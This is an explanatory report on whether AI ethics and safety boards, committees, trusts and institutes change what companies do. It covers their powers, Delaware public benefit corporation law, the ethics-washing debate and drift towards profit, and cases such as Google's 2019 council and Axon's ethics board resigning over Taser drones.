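# AI ethics and safety boards, committees and institutes: do they change what companies and governments do?

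## What are AI ethics and safety bodies, and what would show that one works?

AI ethics and safety bodies are groups that companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations set up to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Some consist of outside experts who meet a few times a year. Others are committees of employees who review products before they go on sale, and at least one holds shares that let it choose most of a company's directors. These bodies spread from the mid-2010s. CMS's *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018), a law firm's note for clients, lists boards at Microsoft, Google's laboratory DeepMind, and Lucid AI, a Texas company with about ten employees.

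The name of an AI ethics or safety body is a poor guide to its powers. A "board", "council" or "committee" can have no powers at all or be able to stop a product. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which covers nearly all of these bodies. Anyone who wants to know whether they change what their founders do has to sort them by their powers and decide beforehand what would count as a change.

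### The kinds of body

An advisory board is a group, usually of outsiders, that gives an organisation advice it is free to ignore. An internal review committee is a group of employees that examines projects or products before they go ahead. A committee of the board of directors is a small group of the company's directors to whom the full board has assigned one subject, such as safety. A controlling body has legal power over the company, such as the right to appoint and remove its directors.

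Governments appoint advisory groups and run AI safety institutes, which test AI models and study their risks but usually have no power to regulate. Universities and non-profits have institutes that mainly do research, sometimes with funding from a technology company.

| Kind | Example | Founder and year | Funder | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board | Axon, maker of Tasers and police cameras, 2018 | Axon | Advise and publish reports |
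| Internal review committee | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI, developer of ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI | Recommend steps to OpenAI's leaders before a release |
| Committee of the board of directors | Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board, 2024 | OpenAI | Have a decision by the company's leaders reversed |
| Controlling body | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic, developer of Claude, 2023 | Anthropic | Appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors |
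| Government institute | AI Security Institute | UK government, 2023 | UK government | Test models, with the developer's consent, and publish findings |
| University institute | Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence | Technical University of Munich, 2019 | Facebook, at the start | Publish research |

OpenAI has two rows because its two groups work at different levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. Under OpenAI's policy, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group. The Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the leaders' decisions, and the board can then order a different decision.

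Some bodies don't fit neatly into any row. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, is made up of outsiders, like an advisory board, but its rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts bind the company.

### A ladder of powers

It helps to put the powers in order of strength:

1. To advise. The organisation may ignore the advice, and it need not ask for any.
2. To be consulted before a decision. The organisation has to ask, though it need not agree.
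3. To publish. Members can put their findings before the public without the founder's permission, so ignoring them may cost the founder some reputation.
4. To delay. A launch waits until the body has finished its review or the company has met a condition.
5. To veto. The launch does not happen.
6. To appoint or remove directors. The body chooses the people who have the last word on everything else.

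A body with a strong power does not automatically hold the weaker ones. Anthropic's trust can appoint directors, but when it comes to releasing a particular model, Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety policy gives the trust a right to receive the decision and the supporting report beforehand. If the trust disliked the release, it would have to work through the directors, which is slow.

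A body's decision is binding if the organisation must follow it under its own rules, a contract or the law, but some of these bind more reliably than others. Managers can often rewrite internal rules. If a company breaks a contract with an outside board, a court will typically award compensation rather than overturn the company's decision. Rights attached to shares are more secure because company law protects them.

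### Directors, their duties and public benefit corporations

The power to choose directors would be the strongest of all because the board has authority over how the company is run. In Delaware, the US state whose law governs many large American companies, the board manages a company's business or directs those who do, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Shareholders own the company and vote on some major transactions. The chief executive runs it from day to day and can be replaced by the board.

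Directors must use this authority for the benefit of the company and its stockholders, to whom they owe two fiduciary duties. The duty of loyalty requires them to put those interests ahead of their own. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide, according to *Ask a MoFo*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In an ordinary Delaware company, they may consider other people's interests only so far as this benefits the stockholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). So a safety recommendation that costs money needs a business reason, such as avoiding lawsuits or keeping customers' trust, though courts give directors considerable leeway in finding one.

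Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding document. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated benefit is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term good, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

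The form is weak because few people can enforce it. Members of the public cannot sue over how directors balance competing interests. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, stockholders would need $2 billion worth of shares to sue.

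Even when stockholders do get to court, the legal standard is lenient toward directors. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports the first Delaware ruling on these directors' duties, issued on July 29, 2026. A company had accepted financing that would raise two investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated it, and the judge dismissed the claims. Directors who strike the required balance meet their duties if they are informed and disinterested and if a person of sound judgment could approve the decision.

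That protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it seems to protect those who do the opposite just as well. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the form permits directors to balance public interests but makes them directly accountable only to stockholders, and gives this as the company's reason for adding the trust.

### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices. They wrote with AI companies in mind, but the same choices can be used to describe most of the bodies in the table.

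The body's responsibilities might include advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, helping to assess particular risks, checking the company's risk management, interpreting its ethical principles, or receiving complaints from whistleblowers. Giving the body more responsibilities is not always better, since Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect it to catch what they miss.

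AI ethics and safety bodies differ legally mainly in whether they are part of the company or separate from it. Employees on an internal committee know the company and hear things early, but management can dismiss them or dissolve the group. A legally separate body is harder to pressure, but it sees only public information and what the company chooses to share.

Membership covers who picks the members, who can remove them and how much time they give. Existing boards have had between 5 and 22 members, and Axon's board held two official meetings a year. An organization that sets up a board and chooses every new member can change the board's direction without overruling it.

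A body's decision-making process includes its voting rules and whether its decisions are binding. Small procedural details can matter a lot. For example, a board that meets only when the company calls a meeting cannot object in time to a launch it wasn't told about.

Resources are money, information and access to outside experts. A company that funds a body through an annual grant can cut the grant after an unwelcome report. Meta tried to reduce this risk by paying several years of its Oversight Board's funding into a trust in advance.

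### How common they are

Estimates of how many companies have an AI ethics or safety body depend heavily on what researchers count and whom they ask. The largest recent count is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers used a language model to read the companies' public documents, spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample and invited companies to correct the results. They found that the board or a committee oversaw AI at 40% of companies, and that 31% had a team or other resource for AI governance. Only 3.8% claimed an AI ethics committee, though it is unclear whether that is a share of all the companies or of the 31%. The method finds only what companies disclose, so the count will miss some committees.

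*Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), by ISS, a firm that analyses companies' governance for investors, reports a much lower figure. Of 3,048 listed US companies, 245 (8%) disclosed that their boards oversee AI. Part of the gap probably comes from the samples, because the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO favoured large companies, while ISS covered most of the US stock market. The Foundation and UNESCO also counted oversight by committees.

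Executives report more of these bodies in surveys. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, surveyed 130 executives in governance and related jobs, largely at US public companies, for an April 2026 report. According to Morrison's summary of the results in *AI Governance* (2026), 52% reported a company-wide AI council, steering committee or equivalent, and 12% reported no formal coordination. Sedgwick, which sells risk and claims services, surveyed 300 senior leaders of Fortune 500 companies. Of these, 70% said they had an AI risk committee and 14% said they were fully ready to deploy AI, according to Fortune's *AI governance becomes board mandate operational reality lags* (2025).

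Most of these committees probably manage how a company uses AI and give priority to cybersecurity and legal liability. The percentages don't show how many of the committees could reject a product.

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. They credited three with board-level oversight of AI risk: OpenAI, the South Korean company Naver and Anthropic, although Anthropic had no dedicated committee. Only Anthropic had a clear oversight body outside its board. They caution that a company may do more or less than its published policy describes.

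### A test for influence

The existence of a body, even one with a veto, does not establish that it changes anything. Four questions get closer:

- Did the body recommend something its founder did not already want?
- Did the founder do it?
- Did it cost the founder anything?
- Would it have happened anyway?

The third question matters because organisations readily accept advice that demands little of them. New principles or a training course are worth something, but a change that requires an organisation to give up money, time or a product it wanted is better evidence that somebody's mind changed. A body that never gets past the first question may be an instance of ethics washing, the use of apparent oversight to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct.

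A hypothetical company sells software that scores video job interviews. It plans to add a feature that guesses from applicants' faces whether they are honest, and expects the feature to bring in $12 million a year, including $2 million from one US state. In January, the company's advisory board recommends dropping the feature. In February, that state bans such features. In March, the company drops the feature everywhere.

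The answer to the first question depends on when managers gave up on the feature. If a plan from December has it launching in April, the board told the company something it did not want to hear. If managers had privately given up on it in December before asking the board, the board merely agreed with them. To answer the second question, somebody has to check in the autumn whether the software has brought back the honesty score as a "confidence" score. The cost is $12 million a year, plus the wasted development work.

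The fourth question is the hard one. The ban would have taken away $2 million whatever the board said, so the board could have influenced only the other $10 million. Suppose a rival without an advisory board was planning the same feature. If the rival went on to sell it in every state where that was still legal, the board looks like a plausible cause of the difference. If the rival also withdrew everywhere in March because large employers had refused to buy, their refusal probably explains both decisions. Minutes of the March meeting that mention the board's advice would help only somewhat, since managers like to cite an ethics board for decisions they made on commercial grounds. The answer may also be mixed, for example if the board's memo gave a worried executive the argument she won with.

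The evidence for the fourth question is rarely this clear with real companies. The test can also miss a committee's influence, because engineers may never propose a product they expect it to refuse, which leaves no recommendation to trace. Nor does the test show whether a board's influence is good, since a board could force a costly change that makes a product worse.

### Why failures are easier to see

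Failures of these bodies tend to become public. Google dissolved an outside council on AI one week after announcing it, and nine of the eleven members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Both cases made news because people objected openly.

The public often can't see when an ethics board has succeeded. If a committee persuades a company to shelve a product in development, customers never hear of the product, and the company has little wish to advertise that it nearly sold something harmful. Advisers who see unreleased products usually have to promise secrecy. CMS wrote in 2018 that a board that accounts for itself in public may have to reveal confidential information, which creates security risks and helps competitors. At that time, Google and DeepMind would not disclose who sat on DeepMind's internal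 ethics board.

The public record therefore probably makes these bodies look worse than they are. Outsiders can't tell how much worse, because a committee that has made ten secret refusals looks the same to them as one that has made none. Companies also have a strong incentive to publicise the recommendations that require little of them. When a company credits a body with an unpublicised success, the claim deserves more weight if a dated document supports it, or if a former member is free to contradict it and does not.

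## Why would an organisation set up a body that can tell it no?

A board or committee that objects to an organisation's plans delays them and sometimes stops a product, so the organisation that set it up must expect something in return. Companies, scholars and critics give four explanations. The organisation may need expertise it lacks, or it may want to limit its own choices so that others can trust it. It may want to look responsible and keep regulators away. Or its employees or founders may want an ally inside the company.

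### Four explanations

Google offered the expertise explanation when it announced its short-lived outside council on AI in 2019, saying the members would provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work". *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) quotes the announcement and describes why a company might need such help. Engineers can't easily foresee how an early design choice will affect a product's users or how regulators will react to it, and few people know enough about both ethics and AI to work well with engineers on these questions. A company in this position wants to hear "no" for much the same reason it wants to hear about a security flaw, and it doesn't need to give the adviser a veto.

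The commitment explanation starts from distrust of the profit motive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, says OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders on the theory that shielded directors would make safer decisions. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, divide this theory into three beliefs: that a company should serve society as well as its investors, that directors chosen by investors won't do this, and that people who answer only to themselves can. Such a structure is meant to make a company's promises believable. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of the company's "obsession with safety and public benefit" (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Any chief executive can say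 that, but the statement carries more weight if somebody else can stop him from acting otherwise.

Critics who favour the third explanation, appearances, think that the founder mainly wants the reputation. Their case is the ethics-washing argument, set out below.

The fourth explanation is that people inside the company want an ally in their disputes. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Employees in that position could use a committee with access to the directors. Founders may want an ally too, because they lose votes as they sell shares to raise money. Anthropic's prospectus calls its seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's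 *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports that the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint most of the directors. Trustees who share the founders' aims would strengthen them against other shareholders. But an ally in a dispute is different from a commitment, which is supposed to restrain the company whoever runs it, including the founders.

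### The ethics-washing argument

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate technology had turned to ethics as the easy option. He called ethics the new "industry self-regulation". As one example, he described a conference panel where a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and by Wagner's account she blamed the British government for that.

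Wagner's other example is the European Commission, which planned to base voluntary AI guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why the Commission did not simply call for those rights to be enforced. When a company violates someone's rights, that person has no legal recourse under a voluntary guideline.

Wagner did not reject ethics as such. He set six minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously:

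- it involves the people affected, early and regularly;
- it provides for independent outside oversight, which need not be public;
- it makes clear how and why decisions were taken;
- it has a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them;
- it does not replace human rights;
- it states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

Many advisory boards would fail the third condition, because the company never has to explain what it did with the advice.

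According to You On AI Field Guide's *Ethics Washing*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, objected to guidelines that looked serious but bound no one, and that gave cover to the industry they were supposed to restrain. The guide also credits him with coining "ethics washing", but Wagner's 2018 essay attributes the term to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge that May.

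Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, likewise saw companies and others using the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation. Luke Munn went furthest in his 2022 work, which Biddle and colleagues cite for the view that the whole discussion of AI ethics is little more than ethics washing.

The argument makes two claims. The first, that companies use ethics bodies to look good, is easy to support with examples. The second, that legislators who would have passed a law hold off because a company has a board, is harder to support. Wagner shows how people talked about ethics in policy debates, but he does not identify a law that failed for this reason.

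### Replies to the charge

One reply is that critics use the term "ethics washing" too loosely. Biddle and colleagues searched a large academic database in April 2024 and found only 20 English-language documents with the term in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Fifteen defined it, some by what an organisation intends and others by what it does. Biddle and colleagues chose conduct because outsiders can observe it. On their definition, an organisation is ethics washing if it signals a commitment to ethics but does not act sufficiently in line with that signal. A company that behaves badly without advertising its ethics is therefore not ethics washing. Neither is one that promises only to obey the law and then obeys it.

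One test of whether an ethics office is real or symbolic is whether it has power, the ability to get other parts of the organisation to do what they would not otherwise do. The test draws on a 1971 theory of organisations, under which an office has power if it copes with uncertainties the organisation faces, is hard to replace, and is so central that removing it would cause serious disruption. By this test, sincere and thoughtful members are not enough. The test may be too generous, since an office could become indispensable by getting doubtful products past regulators.

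Bietti uses "ethics bashing" to describe the opposite mistake of dismissing moral reasoning altogether because companies misuse the word "ethics". Harcourt (2026), in *Expert Comment*, adds that criticising AI can become a way for people to avoid responsibility for the values that AI systems pick up. Harcourt has a professional stake in the matter as interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. But a company's misuse of ethical language doesn't show that ethical questions about its products have no answers.

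Another reply is that weak bodies produce norms and evidence that lawmakers later use. The European Commission was threatening stricter regulation while it drafted voluntary guidelines. Wagner took this to mean that the guidelines would become binding only after companies had violated them often and publicly enough, which he thought was a poor way to protect anyone in the meantime. A defender of such bodies could answer that the guidelines gave lawmakers a first draft, and that each public breach gave them a reason to act. The EU later passed a binding law, the AI Act, so the voluntary stage did not prevent regulation there, though it may have delayed it.

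The last reply is that critics can hold a company even to insincere promises. The best example is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit with a public purpose. Fried and Reiter write that when it tried to curb the power of its non-profit directors in 2025, its origins as a non-profit regulated by Delaware and California made this difficult. Fried told Gioino (2026), in an interview for the Fortune article *Harvard Law*, that the states' attorneys general still require OpenAI's foundation to focus on safety and security. Elon Musk, an early funder, had less success. He sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and a jury ruled against him in May 2026. So it matters who can enforce a promise. OpenAI had written its purpose into the founding document of a charity, and state officials police charities. Critics can quote a list of AI principles on a company's website, but they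 usually can't do much more with it.

### When does a body tell outsiders anything?

Outsiders usually can't see whether a company is careful, but they can see what kind of board it accepts. Economists call a choice like this a signal. It is informative only if a careless company would lose too much by making the same choice.

Suppose being trusted is worth 10 units to any company. A careful company that sets up a board with a veto loses 4, mainly through delays and the occasional mistaken refusal, because it would have dropped most of the dangerous products anyway. A careless company loses 15, because the board blocks products it intended to sell. With an advisory board, either company loses 1 to fees and meetings.

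| Company | Gain from a board with a veto, if trusted | Gain from an advisory board, if trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Careless | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Only the careful company wants the veto, so observers can infer that a company with one is careful. They can't infer this from an advisory board, because both companies would pay 1 to have it.

If observers learn nothing from advisory boards, they won't fully trust a company that has one. Suppose every company has an advisory board and observers know that half of all companies are careful. Each company then gets half the trust, worth 5, and keeps 5 − 1 = 4 after subtracting the burden of the board. A careful company would do better with a veto, which leaves it with 6. But if observers believe that 80% of companies are careful, an advisory board leaves each company with 8 − 1 = 7, and even a careful company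 has no reason to accept a veto. The two options are equal at 70%. On these numbers, companies should be most willing to accept real restraints when the public distrusts their industry.

The signal fails if the careless company also wants a board with a veto. It will want one if trust is worth 20, perhaps because trust wins government contracts, since it then gains 5 overall. It will also want one if it can abolish the board later. It might lose 3 by putting up with the board for a year, gain the 10 from being trusted, and then rewrite the rules before the board blocks anything important. Observers therefore need to know how hard the board is to remove as well as what it can do.

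A careful company's products may also become so profitable that obeying the board costs it 12 instead of 4. The company then loses 2 by keeping a board it set up in good faith.

### Why safety-minded structures may drift towards profit

Several scholars of corporate law expect that to happen. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued this in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then rehired him. Matteo Gatti's 2024 review in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, sets out the steps.

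A company can deny its investors any formal say, as OpenAI did, but its value lies largely in its staff and their knowledge, and staff can leave. Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team, which Tallarita compares to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Tighter rules wouldn't solve the problem, because if a company's founding documents really stopped it from pursuing profit, investors would fund rivals with looser rules, and those rivals would build the technology. Tallarita still wants companies to experiment, for example by choosing directors with more varied outlooks, but he concludes that only governments can handle the gravest risks, with controls like those on nuclear proliferation.

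The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had earlier described something similar, which they named "amoral drift", in companies with many small shareholders. A company's shares might trade at $100 because it avoids a profitable but polluting process. A bidder who plans to use the process offers $110. Each shareholder might prefer the cleaner company, but knows that one small holding won't decide the outcome, and so takes the extra $10. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect such a bid and adopt the polluting process themselves.

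*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies guarded against their shareholders, who were weak, when the stronger groups were their employees and suppliers. These groups also held shares or similar stakes, and the chapter calls them "superstakeholders". An employee who earns only a salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, because she could lose her job after a reckless launch. If she also owns shares, she gains a great deal if the launch succeeds. In early 2024 a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off. When employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs, the board had little bargaining power.

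The chapter discusses paying staff partly for meeting safety goals, but safety is hard to measure, and share awards of this kind typically run for about three years, while some harms may take decades to appear. It also discusses loans that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, but suggests that too few investors would offer them.

Employees may have wanted Altman back because they trusted him or thought the board had explained itself badly, rather than because they wanted money. The chapter describes its own account of their motives as speculative.

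Fried and Reiter accept that such bodies may do too little, but they think others have overlooked the danger that they do too much. Their main case is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold Unilever securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to go on selling the ice cream in Israel indefinitely, which the directors had tried to prevent.

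Fried and Reiter say much the same of OpenAI's directors. All but one of them left, and Altman got his job back. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with bodies that override investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three cases can't establish a general rule, and the directors of Ben & Jerry's may have won some of the disputes that were settled privately over two decades. Mission-minded owners have lasted at other companies, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk, but Fried and Reiter point out that the mission at those companies largely coincides with investors' interests.

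They note that a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could dismiss the trust's members. Gioino quotes Fried as expecting the trustees to use their power but to back down when investors strongly object. That would make a disaster for investors less likely, but it would also make the trust weakest when safety would cost investors the most.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about what a founder will do, and outsiders can check some of these.

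| Why the founder set up the body | Powers | Secrecy | When advice becomes expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks expertise | Advice, with good access to staff and plans | Private discussions, so that managers can speak freely | It follows the advice if persuaded, and otherwise gives reasons |
| It wants to bind itself | A veto or control over directors, hard to revoke | Public rules, though discussions may be private | It complies even when it disagrees |
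| It wants to look responsible | Advice, on topics that the founder picks | Publicity for the members, silence about their advice | It ignores, bypasses or dissolves the body |
| Employees or founders want an ally | Whatever helps their side, such as access to directors | Private pressure, then leaks or resignations if that fails | The result depends on which side is stronger |

A company might set up an advisory board because it wants expertise or because it wants to look responsible. In either case it will accept advice that costs little to follow, and it may accept some expensive advice too. In the signalling example, a company that cares only about its reputation will still follow advice that costs up to 10 to protect it. It can be expected to stop when the advice costs more than the reputation is worth, or when the press loses interest. A company that wants expertise can be expected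 to sometimes follow costly advice that no outsider would have heard about.

Secrecy is hardest to reconcile with the commitment explanation, because people can't rely on a restraint whose terms they don't know. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter noted that the full details of the stockholders' power to dismiss Anthropic's trustees were not public. Investors may have known them, but the public could not judge how firmly the company had bound itself.

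If a body exists because someone powerful wanted an ally, it should lose influence when that person leaves, even if its written powers stay the same. If the organisation is really committed to it, its influence should survive both that departure and a quarter of poor financial results. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

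## What became of the outside advisory boards that companies appointed?

An advisory board cannot make a company do anything, so its influence depends on how much the company values the advice or fears a public dispute. Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, the police-equipment maker Axon and OpenAI have all appointed boards of outsiders. Google's board never met, and Axon's worked for four years before most of its members resigned.

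### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider the hardest questions raised by Google's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The eight members, who were unpaid (Biddle et al.), included a philosopher, a diplomat, a mathematician and the head of a drone company. Google planned four meetings that year and a public report on the discussions.

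Most of the objections concerned one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google employees said she had made anti-trans and anti-immigrant comments. In their letter, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, they accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" over the wellbeing of trans people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. More than 2,400 employees signed the petition against her, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*.

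The appointment of the drone executive, Dyan Gibbens, caused a smaller dispute. It revived worries about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). Google had already dropped a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video after its employees protested. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days, saying the council was not the right forum for him.

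Google ended the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". Ben Wagner, the critic of ethics washing, told KQED that the decision reflected a wider understanding that an ethics board needs a framework for accountability. But the employees had objected mainly to who was on the council, and had asked Google to remove James rather than abolish the council.

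Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who had meant to stay on Google's council, writes in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that members would have spent the whole first meeting, a full day, testing a face-recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. That was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them. A company that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to show outsiders a draft policy, so Google probably did want some expertise. But it abandoned the council as soon as the membership embarrassed it, before the council had advised on anything.

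### DeepMind's ethics board and health reviewers

Google had promised an ethics board once before, when it bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly made the board a condition of the sale. Google kept the membership secret, and outsiders have no record of any advice to compare with the company's decisions.

DeepMind's health business tried a more open arrangement in 2016. While building Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients with signs of kidney injury, it appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers chaired by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. The reviewers had a budget to commission their own investigations and published annual reports. In 2018 they pressed DeepMind Health to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent company.

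That November, Google announced that it would move the Streams team into a new division, Google Health, and the panel ended. The reviewers could investigate and publish, which was more than Google's own council could have done. But they had no say over who owned the business, and the reorganisation removed the separation from Google that had made their work meaningful.

### Axon and face recognition

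Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018 to advise it on new policing technologies, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*. Its members were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law, organised the meetings, did research and drafted the board's reports, which it published on its website.

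Axon's ethics board concluded in its first report, in 2019, that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify its use on police body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell face-matching on its cameras for the time being, though it kept researching the technology. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) credits the board's work with prompting the decision.

The change plausibly cost Axon money, since police departments might have bought the feature it gave up. The amount is hard to estimate because Axon would have had to sell a feature that its own advisers had called unreliable, and San Francisco had banned police use of face recognition the month before.

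In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), former members also credit the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data and to promote legislation on licence-plate readers. According to The ALI Adviser, the board had called for regulation of these readers in October 2019, when Axon was about to enter the market. Axon could support regulation and still sell the readers, so it probably gave up less by following that advice than by following the advice on face recognition.

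### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it was planning a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the review that followed, which took more than a year. The board considered only the use it found most persuasive, in which a drone would bring the Taser close to an armed person while officers stayed at a safe distance. Police often use a gun in that situation because a Taser works only within about 25 feet.

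The board designed a pilot programme before voting on whether Axon should run it. A human would decide on every shot, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor had confirmed that firing it was lawful and within policy. Police would need authorisation from legislators and would have to publish information about each use, including video. Axon could disable the weapon if a customer misused it.

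Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce the use of force. Only three studies could separate cause from coincidence at all, and they disagreed:

- In Chicago, police used force 10% more often after they received Tasers, and they did not use guns any less.
- In a British study, officers used force 23% more often on shifts where some of them carried Tasers, although the officers who had Tasers may already have been more aggressive.
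- In Las Vegas, officers seemed to use Tasers in place of more severe force, but in a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The minority pointed out that US police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority doubted that the safeguards would hold outside the trial. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. Officers who break the rules rarely pay damages themselves, and those fired by one agency often find work at another. Members also considered whether Axon would set a high standard for the industry or open a market in which rivals sold armed drones with fewer safeguards.

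Less than three weeks after the vote, and before the board had explained its reasoning to the company, Axon announced a much larger plan. On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The drones might be stored in school ceilings, and remote operators would steer them using the school's cameras.

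The board had discussed school shootings only briefly and had never evaluated this use. One of the members' practical objections was that mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser. Members had also warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance, which the plan depended on. Axon told them about the announcement shortly before making it. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

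Nine members resigned on June 6. Sources differ on the board's size. Schuett and colleagues give eleven members, and Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives thirteen. The statement on the Policing Project's website, signed by nine people, records the eight-to-four vote, which makes twelve members. The 2023 report by the same nine people also says that nine of twelve resigned.

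Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned must have supported it. The resignations were therefore about more than whether police should have armed drones. The nine wrote that they had known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time Axon had also broken its promise to consult them, and they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

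### What the resignations changed

Axon paused the project, and most of the evidence suggests that the resignations prompted the pause. Friedman and colleagues write that Axon paused in light of the resignations. In a statement quoted in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith called it "unfortunate" that some members had chosen to withdraw, so he already knew that they were leaving. However, Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, described the company as withdrawing its plan and the members as resigning anyway, which would mean that the resignations did not cause the pause.

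The members who resigned were not the only people putting pressure on Axon. EFF (2022), a digital-rights group whose surveillance litigation director had sat on the board, thanked both them and the people who had protested on social media. Still, Axon had pressed ahead after the board voted privately against a much narrower project, and it stopped within days of a public dispute.

Axon lost little by pausing, because it had no drone to sell. By January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to try to make armed drones more acceptable. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company whose drones could carry a device meant to distract people with a noise as loud as a rifle. Axon told The Markup in September 2023 that it was still exploring Taser drones but had none for sale. A charitable foundation that held Axon shares had meanwhile asked other shareholders to vote to end the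 programme.

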